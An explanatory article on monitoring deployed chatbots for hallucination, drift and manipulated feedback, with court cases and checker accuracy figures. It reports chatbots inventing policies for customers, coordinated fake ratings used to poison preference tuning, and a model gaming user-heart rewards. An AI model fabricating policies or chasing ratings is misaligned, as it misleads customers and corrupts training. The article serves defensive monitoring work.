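# Monitoring deployed chatbots for hallucination, behavioural drift and manipulated feedback

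## How a deployed chatbot can go wrong after release

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a lot of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies use chatbots to answer customer questions, search documents and help with everyday writing. They normally test a chatbot on prepared questions before release, but afterwards users ask things that no tester thought of, engineers change the surrounding software, and the model's supplier may replace the model. Monitoring means checking, for as long as the service runs, whether its answers are still good.

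Much of the work of monitoring a deployed chatbot goes into three failures: hallucination, behavioural drift and manipulated feedback. A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. For example, a shop's chatbot might promise a three-year guarantee when the shop gives two years. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training and grading. Most tests penalise admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing.

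*Behavioural drift* is a change over time in how a deployed system answers the same kind of request, whatever the cause. The shop's chatbot might quote the guarantee correctly through May, then in June start referring everyone who asks about it to a telephone line. *Malicious reinforcement* is the deliberate use of ratings, conversations or stored memory to make a system repeat behaviour that an attacker wants. A rival seller could use fifty accounts to click thumbs-up whenever the chatbot calls one of the shop's kettles unsafe.

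### The path of one request

A customer might ask a shop's chatbot, "My kettle broke after 26 months. Is it still covered?" The shop's software puts the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, before the question. It then searches the shop's documents for passages about guarantees and adds the closest matches. The model uses all this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens; at zero, it always picks the most likely one.

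Filters then screen the text for forbidden content. The customer reads the answer and may rate it. The service keeps a *log* of the request, answer, settings and feedback. The linked entries for one request, including the document search and any checks, form its *trace*. Something can go wrong at each of these stages.

| Stage | What can enter there |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Drift, when the operator rewrites the instructions |
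| Retrieved documents | Hallucination, when the right page is missing; drift, when pages change or go out of date |
| Model | Hallucination, when it fills a gap with a plausible detail; drift, when the supplier changes it |
| Sampling | Hallucination, when a false token wins the draw; drift, when settings or serving software change |
| Filters | Drift, when a new rule blocks harmless answers |
| User rating | Malicious reinforcement, through coordinated votes |
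| Log and stored memory | Malicious reinforcement, when planted conversations return as training data or as context |

Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. An answer is *grounded* if the documents supplied to the model support every claim in it. In *Generally Available*, a post on Microsoft's product blog, skohlmeier (2026) points out that an answer can be ungrounded either because the search missed the relevant passage or because the model failed to use a good passage that the search found. These failures need different fixes, which is a reason to score the search separately from the answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if a shop shortened its guarantee last week and the old page is still in the index.

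### Where drift comes from

The supplier can change the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may release new versions under the same name, and that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help customers track such changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

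Changes to the software around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which replacing only the serving software, the programs that run the model and return its output, changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Worn-out processors in Microsoft's cloud have also produced gibberish.

A document index that was current last month may be out of date today, even if the model has not changed. Users also change what they ask. If a recall brings in thousands of questions about a faulty plug, the chatbot's average score may fall even though it handles each kind of question exactly as before. An operator can distinguish this from behavioural drift by scoring each *slice* of traffic (one topic, language or product version) separately.

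### Why ordinary software monitoring misses these failures

Standard monitoring tools count errors, time responses and check that servers are running. They can miss a fluent false answer because the server returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, whether the answer is true or false. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures silent, as opposed to loud ones such as crashes. They work for a company that sells gateway software for language models, so they have an interest in the subject, but they describe a specific case in which two processes served the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the other's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete history, but every request returned HTTP 200, and error rates and response times looked normal. They noticed the problem only because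 a separate test of conversational consistency gave worse scores under heavy load.

The best figures on how operators find out about failures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Humans reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Of the severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, 14.5% involved a service that returned invalid output without reporting an error. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which explains part of the difference in human reporting, and monitoring tools have improved since.

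A more recent case suggests they have not closed it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes one live system whose 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of its silent failures. According to a sequel, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a person eventually found roughly 70% of those failures by reading the output as a user would. The sample is 22 incidents in a single system, and by design it contains only failures that the tests missed. The passing tests therefore prove little, and the share that a human reader caught is more informative.

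A second obstacle is that live questions, unlike those in a test set, come without an answer key. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists this among the barriers to monitoring. An expert could work out the correct reply to the kettle question in a few minutes, but could not do the same for a hundred thousand questions a day.

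The same prompt can also produce different answers when nothing has changed. At ordinary temperatures this is deliberate, since sampling involves chance, but it also happens at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from one open model that was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

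The answers vary because computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the order depends partly on the batch size, which changes with how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference determines which one the model picks. When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the better version of their fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

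Most services therefore accept some variation in their answers, and its size depends on the model and the settings. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts to two small models. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other; at 0.7 it was almost 99% for both. She measured wording, so many of those differences were harmless paraphrase. Two different answers to the same prompt are not evidence of drift. An operator first needs a *null test*, a comparison of two samples from the same unchanged model, to see how much apparent change is noise.

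### AI judges, precision and recall

People cannot read every answer, so operators often use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. The operator writes a rubric, such as a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of each grade. The judge receives the rubric, the question, the answer and often the retrieved documents.

Precision and recall measure how well a judge detects faults. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of real faults that it flags. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives enough detail to calculate both. The judge and the human raters agreed that 61.2% of answers were correct and 27.1% were incorrect. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which the humans rejected. Its precision in flagging wrong answers was therefore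 about 72% (27.1 out of 37.9), and its recall was about 97% (27.1 out of 28.0).

The judge's precision would be lower with a better chatbot. In the legal test, 28% of the answers were wrong. If only 1% were wrong and the judge erred at the same rates, then out of 10,000 answers it would catch 97 of the 100 wrong ones but also flag about 1,485 of the 9,900 right ones, so precision would drop to roughly 6%. Reviewers would spend a larger share of their time on false alarms as wrong answers became rarer.

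Judges can also be too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a university policy assistant and compared its judge, GPT-5.4, with human raters on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores for whether the documents supported the answers were close (1.67 from the judge, 1.63 from the humans), but for correctness the judge averaged 1.44 and the humans 1.24. Agreement on individual answers was weaker than the averages suggest. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 for support and only 0.14 for correctness. A judge that has the documents can check support by comparing texts, but correctness may depend on information the documents leave out.

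A judge is a language model too, so it can hallucinate. The daily AI reviewer in *When Errors Become Narratives* found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also reported that a text had been cut off when it had not. Kaplan reasonably argues that such flaws matter less for detecting change than for measuring quality, because biases that are the same before and after a chatbot update largely cancel in the comparison. The argument fails when the judge can't detect the kind of change that occurred, and it holds only if the judge hasn't been updated in the meantime.

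### How ratings become training data

A user's thumbs-up affects the model only if the operator later uses it for *preference tuning*, further training that makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The usual method starts by training a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its social chatbots over 15 versions. Paid annotators compared pairs of answers, many of them to prompts from logged conversations. The reward model gives each answer a score and is trained to score the preferred answer higher. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Meta then trained the chatbot to produce answers that score well, tested it on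 a share of users, released it and collected new conversations.

Meta's team relied mainly on annotators because it found user signals noisy, but another Meta group used the signals directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged answers to predict whether a user would react with a heart. During tuning, the chatbot produced four candidate answers at a time, and the best-scoring one guided the update, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the strongest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness scores fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model could also start ending replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often gave a heart when they said goodbye.

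That system went wrong without an attack, because the model learned to produce what the ratings rewarded. OpenAI had the same problem on a far larger scale with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. An attacker could also cause it deliberately by submitting manipulated ratings. Only about 0.1% of messages in Han and colleagues' data received a heart. At that rate, a service with 200,000 messages a month would collect 200 hearts, and 50 more from coordinated accounts would make up a fifth of the total. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", yet they left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward to contain them. That may work against dangerous content, but it offers little protection against false claims about everyday products such as kettles.

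### When checks can run

Checking answers before displaying them can keep false ones from reaching users, but it makes users wait longer. OpenAI's documentation page *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two modes for its Guardrails software. By default, the software holds the answer back until every check has finished. In streaming mode, it shows the words as the model produces them and runs the output checks at the same time, so a forbidden passage may be visible briefly before a check stops it.

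Checks made minutes after an answer can be slower and more thorough, because no user is waiting. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents that reviews each session within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people. To save money, operators may check only a sample. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of ten evaluations an hour, or 240 a day. At that rate, a fault in one answer per thousand would enter the sample about once every four days, and the judge would still have to recognise it.

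Periodic review covers days or months of stored answers. Operators often combine it with a *fixed test set*, an unchanging list of prompts that they run repeatedly. Microsoft recommends scheduled runs of this kind for detecting drift. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the score cannot come from a change in what users ask. The stored answers include responses to questions that no test author foresaw.

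Which failures a check can find depends on when it runs. A check made before the customer reads an answer can catch a false sentence about a guarantee. It often can't catch drift, because a polite referral to a telephone line looks acceptable by itself and becomes suspicious only when compared with last month's answers. Coordinated ratings also look ordinary one at a time, and the operator must review them before the next round of preference tuning, while deleting them is still enough. After that round they have influenced the model, and the quickest remedy is a *rollback*, a return of the live system to an earlier version.

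## Air Canada's chatbot and checking answers against company documents

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a much-cited ruling on a chatbot's false answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another Air Canada page, where the policy was that customers could not claim the fare once their travel was complete.

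Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. He applied for the refund on 17 November, but Air Canada refused to pay it. In February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative replied 89 days after the conversation, admitting that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointing to the link and saying that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. As far as the ruling shows, the airline learned of the error from Moffatt.

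Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

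He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

Nobody outside the airline knows whether a language model wrote the answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves open whether the chatbot used AI at all. The chat took place before the release of ChatGPT, so an employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script. In that case, one comparison with the policy page before launch would have been enough to catch the error. A language model writes a new answer for each customer, so its answers have to be compared with the policy for as long as the service runs.

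### Cursor's invented rule and the rulings of 2026

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", quoted by eWeek, saying that the logouts were intentional because Cursor worked with "one device per subscription" for security. No such rule existed, and Sam was a bot. The user did not suspect this and posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers took it as confirmation of a new policy, according to *company apologizes after ai support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica story. Co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy", as reprinted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). He attributed the episode to a hallucination and a bug in session management, according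 to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

Air Canada's and Cursor's chatbots made different kinds of error. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) separates evident conflict, where an answer contradicts its source, from baseless information, where it adds details that the source lacks. Air Canada's answer contradicted an existing page. Cursor's probably contradicted nothing, since a company has little reason to publish a page about a limit it does not impose. A checker that looks only for contradictions would probably have missed Cursor's error.

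A German court dealt with a similar case in 2026. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. The directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, had never completed specialist training. Two other answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. Aesthetify told the court that its contractor had supplied the chatbot only with the company's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that those texts contained no false statements about the directors' qualifications.

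The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. It prohibited the false titles, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The judges replied that the company controlled the chatbot, and that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. After the complaint, Aesthetify had quickly added an instruction to answer neutrally to questions containing the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor), and a filter that suppresses the word. The judges reasoned that patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications, and that the company could have made such an easy fix before launch. However, Aesthetify had at some point advertised other doctors on its staff who did hold specialist titles, and the filter would also suppress a true answer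 about them.

The judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats it and *Moffatt* as a sign that courts will hold companies to what their chatbots tell customers. DLA Piper found no comparable US decision, though a 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held a search engine operator directly liable for false AI-generated overviews, which the court treated as the operator's own content.

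The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in January 2026, when it dismissed a user's claim over a general-purpose chatbot's error. As Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* recounts, the chatbot gave the user the wrong address for a university campus and promised ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The court held that a provider must take reasonable measures but need not guarantee accuracy. The different outcomes make some sense, because the provider of a general chatbot can't hold an authoritative document on every campus in China, whereas Air Canada had written the rule that its chatbot got wrong.

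### Checking an answer claim by claim

A company that holds the correct documents can compare each answer with them. Most tools for this start by splitting the answer into claims, short statements that can each be true or false on their own. RAGAS, a tool described in *GSAR* (2026), uses a language model to split the answer and then has an AI judge decide which claims the retrieved documents support. The checker can reuse the passages that the chatbot retrieved or run a new search for each claim. New searches take more computation but may find a page that the first search missed.

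The judge then tests each claim against the passages. The system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) first compares a claim with overlapping sections of the documents, then checks it against the full text, using the first result as a guide. The second check helps when a rule and its exception are several paragraphs apart.

The results of checking answers against company documents depend heavily on how strictly the operator defines "supported". In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) told GPT-6 Astra to accept a claim only if the evidence stated or directly entailed every important part of it. The model had to reject claims with a missing part, a wrong number or date, or too broad a scope, and it could not use outside knowledge. During a revision, they also told it to reject claims about the wrong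 entity. The Aesthetify case suggests why this last rule is useful, since a web page about one doctor's specialist title might look like support for giving the same title to another. Answers that combine facts wrongly might also look supported. Blick's *Falsche Infos vom KI-Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* reports that the chatbot of the Swiss mobile provider GoMo confused two pieces of information and told a father that his daughter's plan included three gigabytes of data in France. She came home to a bill for 44 francs, which the parent company refunded only after a consumer programme intervened.

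Applied to the Air Canada answer, with the passage that the tribunal quoted from the linked page, the check would give these results:

| Claim in the answer | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | Both sides agreed that it does | Supported |
| A customer who has already travelled can apply | The policy excludes requests after travel is complete | Contradicted |
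| The deadline is 90 days after the ticket's issue | The quoted passage gives no deadline | Unsupported by this passage |
| The customer applies with the refund form | The quoted passage mentions no form | Unsupported by this passage |

The checker would not have needed a clever search, because the chatbot's own answer linked to the right page.

Next, the operator has to turn four results into one decision. RAGAS reports the fraction of claims that have support, here one in four. If another part of the page had mentioned the form and the deadline, the score would have been 0.75 and the answer would have met a pass mark of 0.7, even though its one false claim was the one Moffatt acted on. For questions about refunds and prices, it is better to fail the whole answer if any detail is invented or altered, as the prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) does.

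Asking a judge to assess the whole answer is simpler, but it can miss this kind of error. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a test on notes that AI systems had extracted and stored as memories. Given the original text and the stored version, the judge had to decide whether the memory would mislead a later reader. It missed 14 of the 20 misleading memories that a human labeller had flagged, often on the grounds that the core fact had survived. The sample is small, and a different prompt might do better. Still, the Air Canada answer similarly attached a false condition to a true central fact (the fares exist).

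If a claim fails, the software can block the answer and show a link or a fixed message instead. It can also send the passage back to the model with a request to rewrite, then check the new version. In this case, the rewrite should tell the customer to apply before travelling. The software can also escalate the conversation to an employee, or let the answer through and log the failed claim for later review. A log is useful even when the check misses an error, because the operator can search it once a customer complains. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a wrong answer may oblige a company to find out whether other users were affected. Air Canada could have done so by searching its stored chats for "already travelled".

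### How accurate the checkers are

The most extensive recent figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that combines 11 datasets. Each item pairs a claim with a document, and human labellers have decided whether the document supports the claim. The benchmark ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

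Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran their company's checker on all 29,320 test claims and scored 79.5%, about the same as the best published result from anyone else. The test was not independent, but they fixed the checker's settings before the run and released its prediction for every claim. The checker runs each part of a claim through two fast, cheap models. It also uses a slower, more expensive model unless both are highly confident that the claim has support, and it counts a contradiction only when two models agree.

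Used alone, each of the two cheap models accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy hides this gap because it averages the two rates. When both models were highly confident that a claim had support, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims.

A stronger model does not help much. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the expensive model alone scored 79.6% and the full system 80.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson report that Do Rosario and Atef also found no significant difference in accuracy between a frontier model and one that returns only probabilities, though the two models made different mistakes.

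Results also vary widely with the material. Hobbs and Hinson report 90.6% on one dataset and 60.0% on another, ExpertQA. All seven systems in their comparison scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the questions or the human labels rather than from any one checker. The dataset closest to a support chatbot is probably RAGTruth, where their system reached 87.8%. According to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), RAGTruth consists of answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied material, with human annotations marking the errors. Those models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama-2, and current models may make errors that are harder to spot.

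Vendors' comparisons with rival products need more caution. *Deepchecks* (2026) reports AUC, the probability that a checker ranks a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one. On a test with errors that GPT-4 had been asked to write, the vendor's tool scored 0.92 and two rivals scored 0.83 and 0.65. On 1,000 biomedical questions the gap narrowed, with the vendor's tool at 0.84 and the rivals at 0.80 and 0.78. The rivals ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face at a particular setting. To find that out, the operator has to label a sample of its own chatbot's answers by hand and compare the checker's results with the labels.

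### Errors that pass the check

Even a perfect checker would approve an answer that repeated an outdated page, such as the shop's old guarantee. Documents can also contradict each other. Rivers noted that Air Canada never explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, and that the airline did not file the part of its tariff (the contract terms for its flights) that it relied on. An operator needs to decide in advance which document prevails, because the texts alone may not make that clear.

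The checker raises a false alarm if its search misses the page that supports a true claim, and it may pass a false claim if the search finds the general rule but misses the exception. In the Cursor case, a search for device limits would probably have found nothing relevant. A strict checker flags any claim that lacks evidence, but one that accepts a claim when the search finds nothing would have let Sam's email go out. Detectors that read a model's internal state avoid this weakness because they do not depend on a document search.

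An answer can also mislead by omission. The checker's prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* includes an explicit instruction not to fail an answer for leaving information out. This is sensible, since no short answer contains everything, but it means the checker can miss misleading omissions. The *Moffatt* decision illustrates the problem. On the day of the chat, Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada, and a representative quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could apply after travelling, yet a groundedness check on that call would have found nothing wrong.

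Finally, a chatbot can describe a policy correctly but apply it wrongly to a particular customer, as Mondaq points out. The shop's chatbot from the kettle example might quote the two-year guarantee accurately, then tell a customer whose kettle broke after 26 months that it was still covered. To catch this, the checker needs the customer's details as well as the policy, and must work out whether the guarantee had expired.

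### False alarms, and whether to block or queue

How to respond to an alarm depends on how often alarms are correct. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

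Only 160 of the 650 alarms are right, or about one in four.

The measured rates are worse than the ones assumed here. A checker that caught 67% of wrong answers and flagged 11% of right ones, like the cheap models in Hobbs and Hinson's test, would produce 134 catches and 1,078 false alarms, so only one alarm in nine would be right. Those rates are for single claims, and an answer can contain several. If an answer contains four supported claims and the checker accepts each with 89% probability, it accepts all four only 63% of the time (0.89⁴), assuming independent errors. To wrongly flag only 5% of such answers, it would have to accept nearly 99% of supported claims.

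As in the legal test, alarms are more often correct when errors are common. If 10% of answers were wrong, almost two in three of this checker's alarms would be correct. That error rate may be more realistic for some uses. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard on which the newest models from four large companies added unsupported content to between 6.5% and 19.2% of document summaries in October 2026.

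An operator can also set the checker to flag fewer answers. Compared with the expensive model alone, Hobbs and Hinson's two-model rule accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. The two changes nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy. But with 9,800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, they would mean about 265 fewer false alarms and four more missed errors. Operators should therefore choose a checker by its results at their own chatbot's error rate rather than by its place on a leaderboard.

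Blocking every flagged answer in the table would stop 160 false answers and withhold 490 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than about three times as much harm as a withheld correct one. That is probably not the case for a question about which colours a kettle comes in, but it probably is for refund rules, where a customer whose answer is withheld has to telephone, while Moffatt's false answer cost Air Canada C$812.02 and led to months of correspondence. It makes sense to block flagged answers on the few topics where false ones do the most harm and be more lenient elsewhere. Rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them makes false alarms less harmful, because the customer still gets an answer after a slightly longer wait.

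Queuing alarms for staff to review avoids delaying customers but takes staff time. At two minutes each, 650 alarms would take almost 22 hours to read. Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false flags, and here three out of four would be false. The customer has also already read the answer, so the reviewer has to send a correction before the customer acts on it. Moffatt booked the flight to Toronto on the day of the chat, so a correction the next morning would have come too late for that ticket, but in time for the return ticket, bought five days later.

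## Detecting invented names and dates while an answer is being written

A company can compare an answer with its documents only if the documents cover the question. If its chatbot answers general questions about medicine, law or history, it may have no suitable documents, and searching for evidence takes time. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs no documents when it runs. The detector uses numbers the language model already computes while writing to estimate, for each token, the probability that it is part of an invented detail.

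The detector focuses on *entities*, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear start and end, so the detector can score it as soon as the model has written it. A checker that works on whole claims usually has to wait for the end of the sentence.

### Labelling the training examples

The detector learns from answers in which the false entities are marked. To collect these answers, Obeso and colleagues took LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Each prompt ended by asking for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent something.

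Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. An entity had to be both real and correct in context, so a real judge's name attached to the wrong case would count as an error. Unverifiable entities also counted as hallucinations.

A person who looked up 50 of the entities agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time. In a larger check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) but also rejected 15.8% of the entities it picked out in the unaltered text. The researchers used Claude's labels both to train the detector and to test it on long answers, so labelling errors limit how well it could learn and how precisely its performance can be measured.

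### What a linear probe does

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

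Here *h* is the token's hidden state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same formula that turns the gap between two reward-model scores into a probability. Obeso and colleagues attached the probe 95% of the way through the model's layers, at layer 30. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, so the model and its answers stay the same.

A stronger version also uses *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra trainable numbers inserted into the layers below the probe. Training adjusts them to make the hidden states of true and false entities easier to tell apart. The model uses the same hidden states to choose its next token, so the adapters also change what it writes. With no restriction on such changes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the altered model had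 a win rate of 35.9% against the original.

To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from their original values. With a fairly strong penalty, the MMLU score was 71.2% and the win rate 52.8%, and detection was almost as good as before. Installing adapters still changes the live model, so operators should test it for behavioural drift, as they would after any other update.

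### Finding the telling token

If a model writes that someone was "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the error may lie entirely in the final token, "02". Training the probe to flag every token in the phrase would teach it to treat "born" and "in" as signs of a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues therefore score an entity by its highest-scoring token, and they designed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, to match:

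Loss = (1 − ω) × Σ aᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all marked entities. The label *y* is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so the loss is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The factor *a* is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are ordinary words that would otherwise dominate the training.

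Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, and the year is false. Before weighting, the first sum adds losses of 3.0, 3.0, 2.3 and 0.1, almost all because the probe did not flag the harmless tokens. The second sum adds only 0.1, because it uses only the highest score, 0.90. If the year were true, that score would add 2.3 to the second sum. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the feedback shifts from every token to the most informative one in each entity.

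### How well the probes worked

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with two simpler kinds of detector. *Output confidence* uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. One such measure, entropy, is high when many tokens are almost equally likely. *Semantic entropy* measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning. The table gives the AUC for the larger model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

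| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The trivia scores probably overstate how well every method works, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. More surprisingly, probes trained only on factual entities could often tell wrong mathematics solutions from right ones, so they may respond to something more general than invented names.

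With each method set to wrongly flag 10% of correct entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the false entities in LongFact answers, the linear probe caught 65% and semantic entropy caught 39%. At that setting, an answer with 20 correct entities would have two false alarms on average. Obeso and colleagues themselves consider this performance too unreliable for production use.

The probes transferred well between models. A probe trained on one model's answers usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of its normal result on another model's answers. Larger models worked better as detectors, but errors in their own answers were harder to detect. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well as one trained on Mistral's own, so an operator can reuse the published labels instead of paying for new ones. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored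 about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many examples they had.

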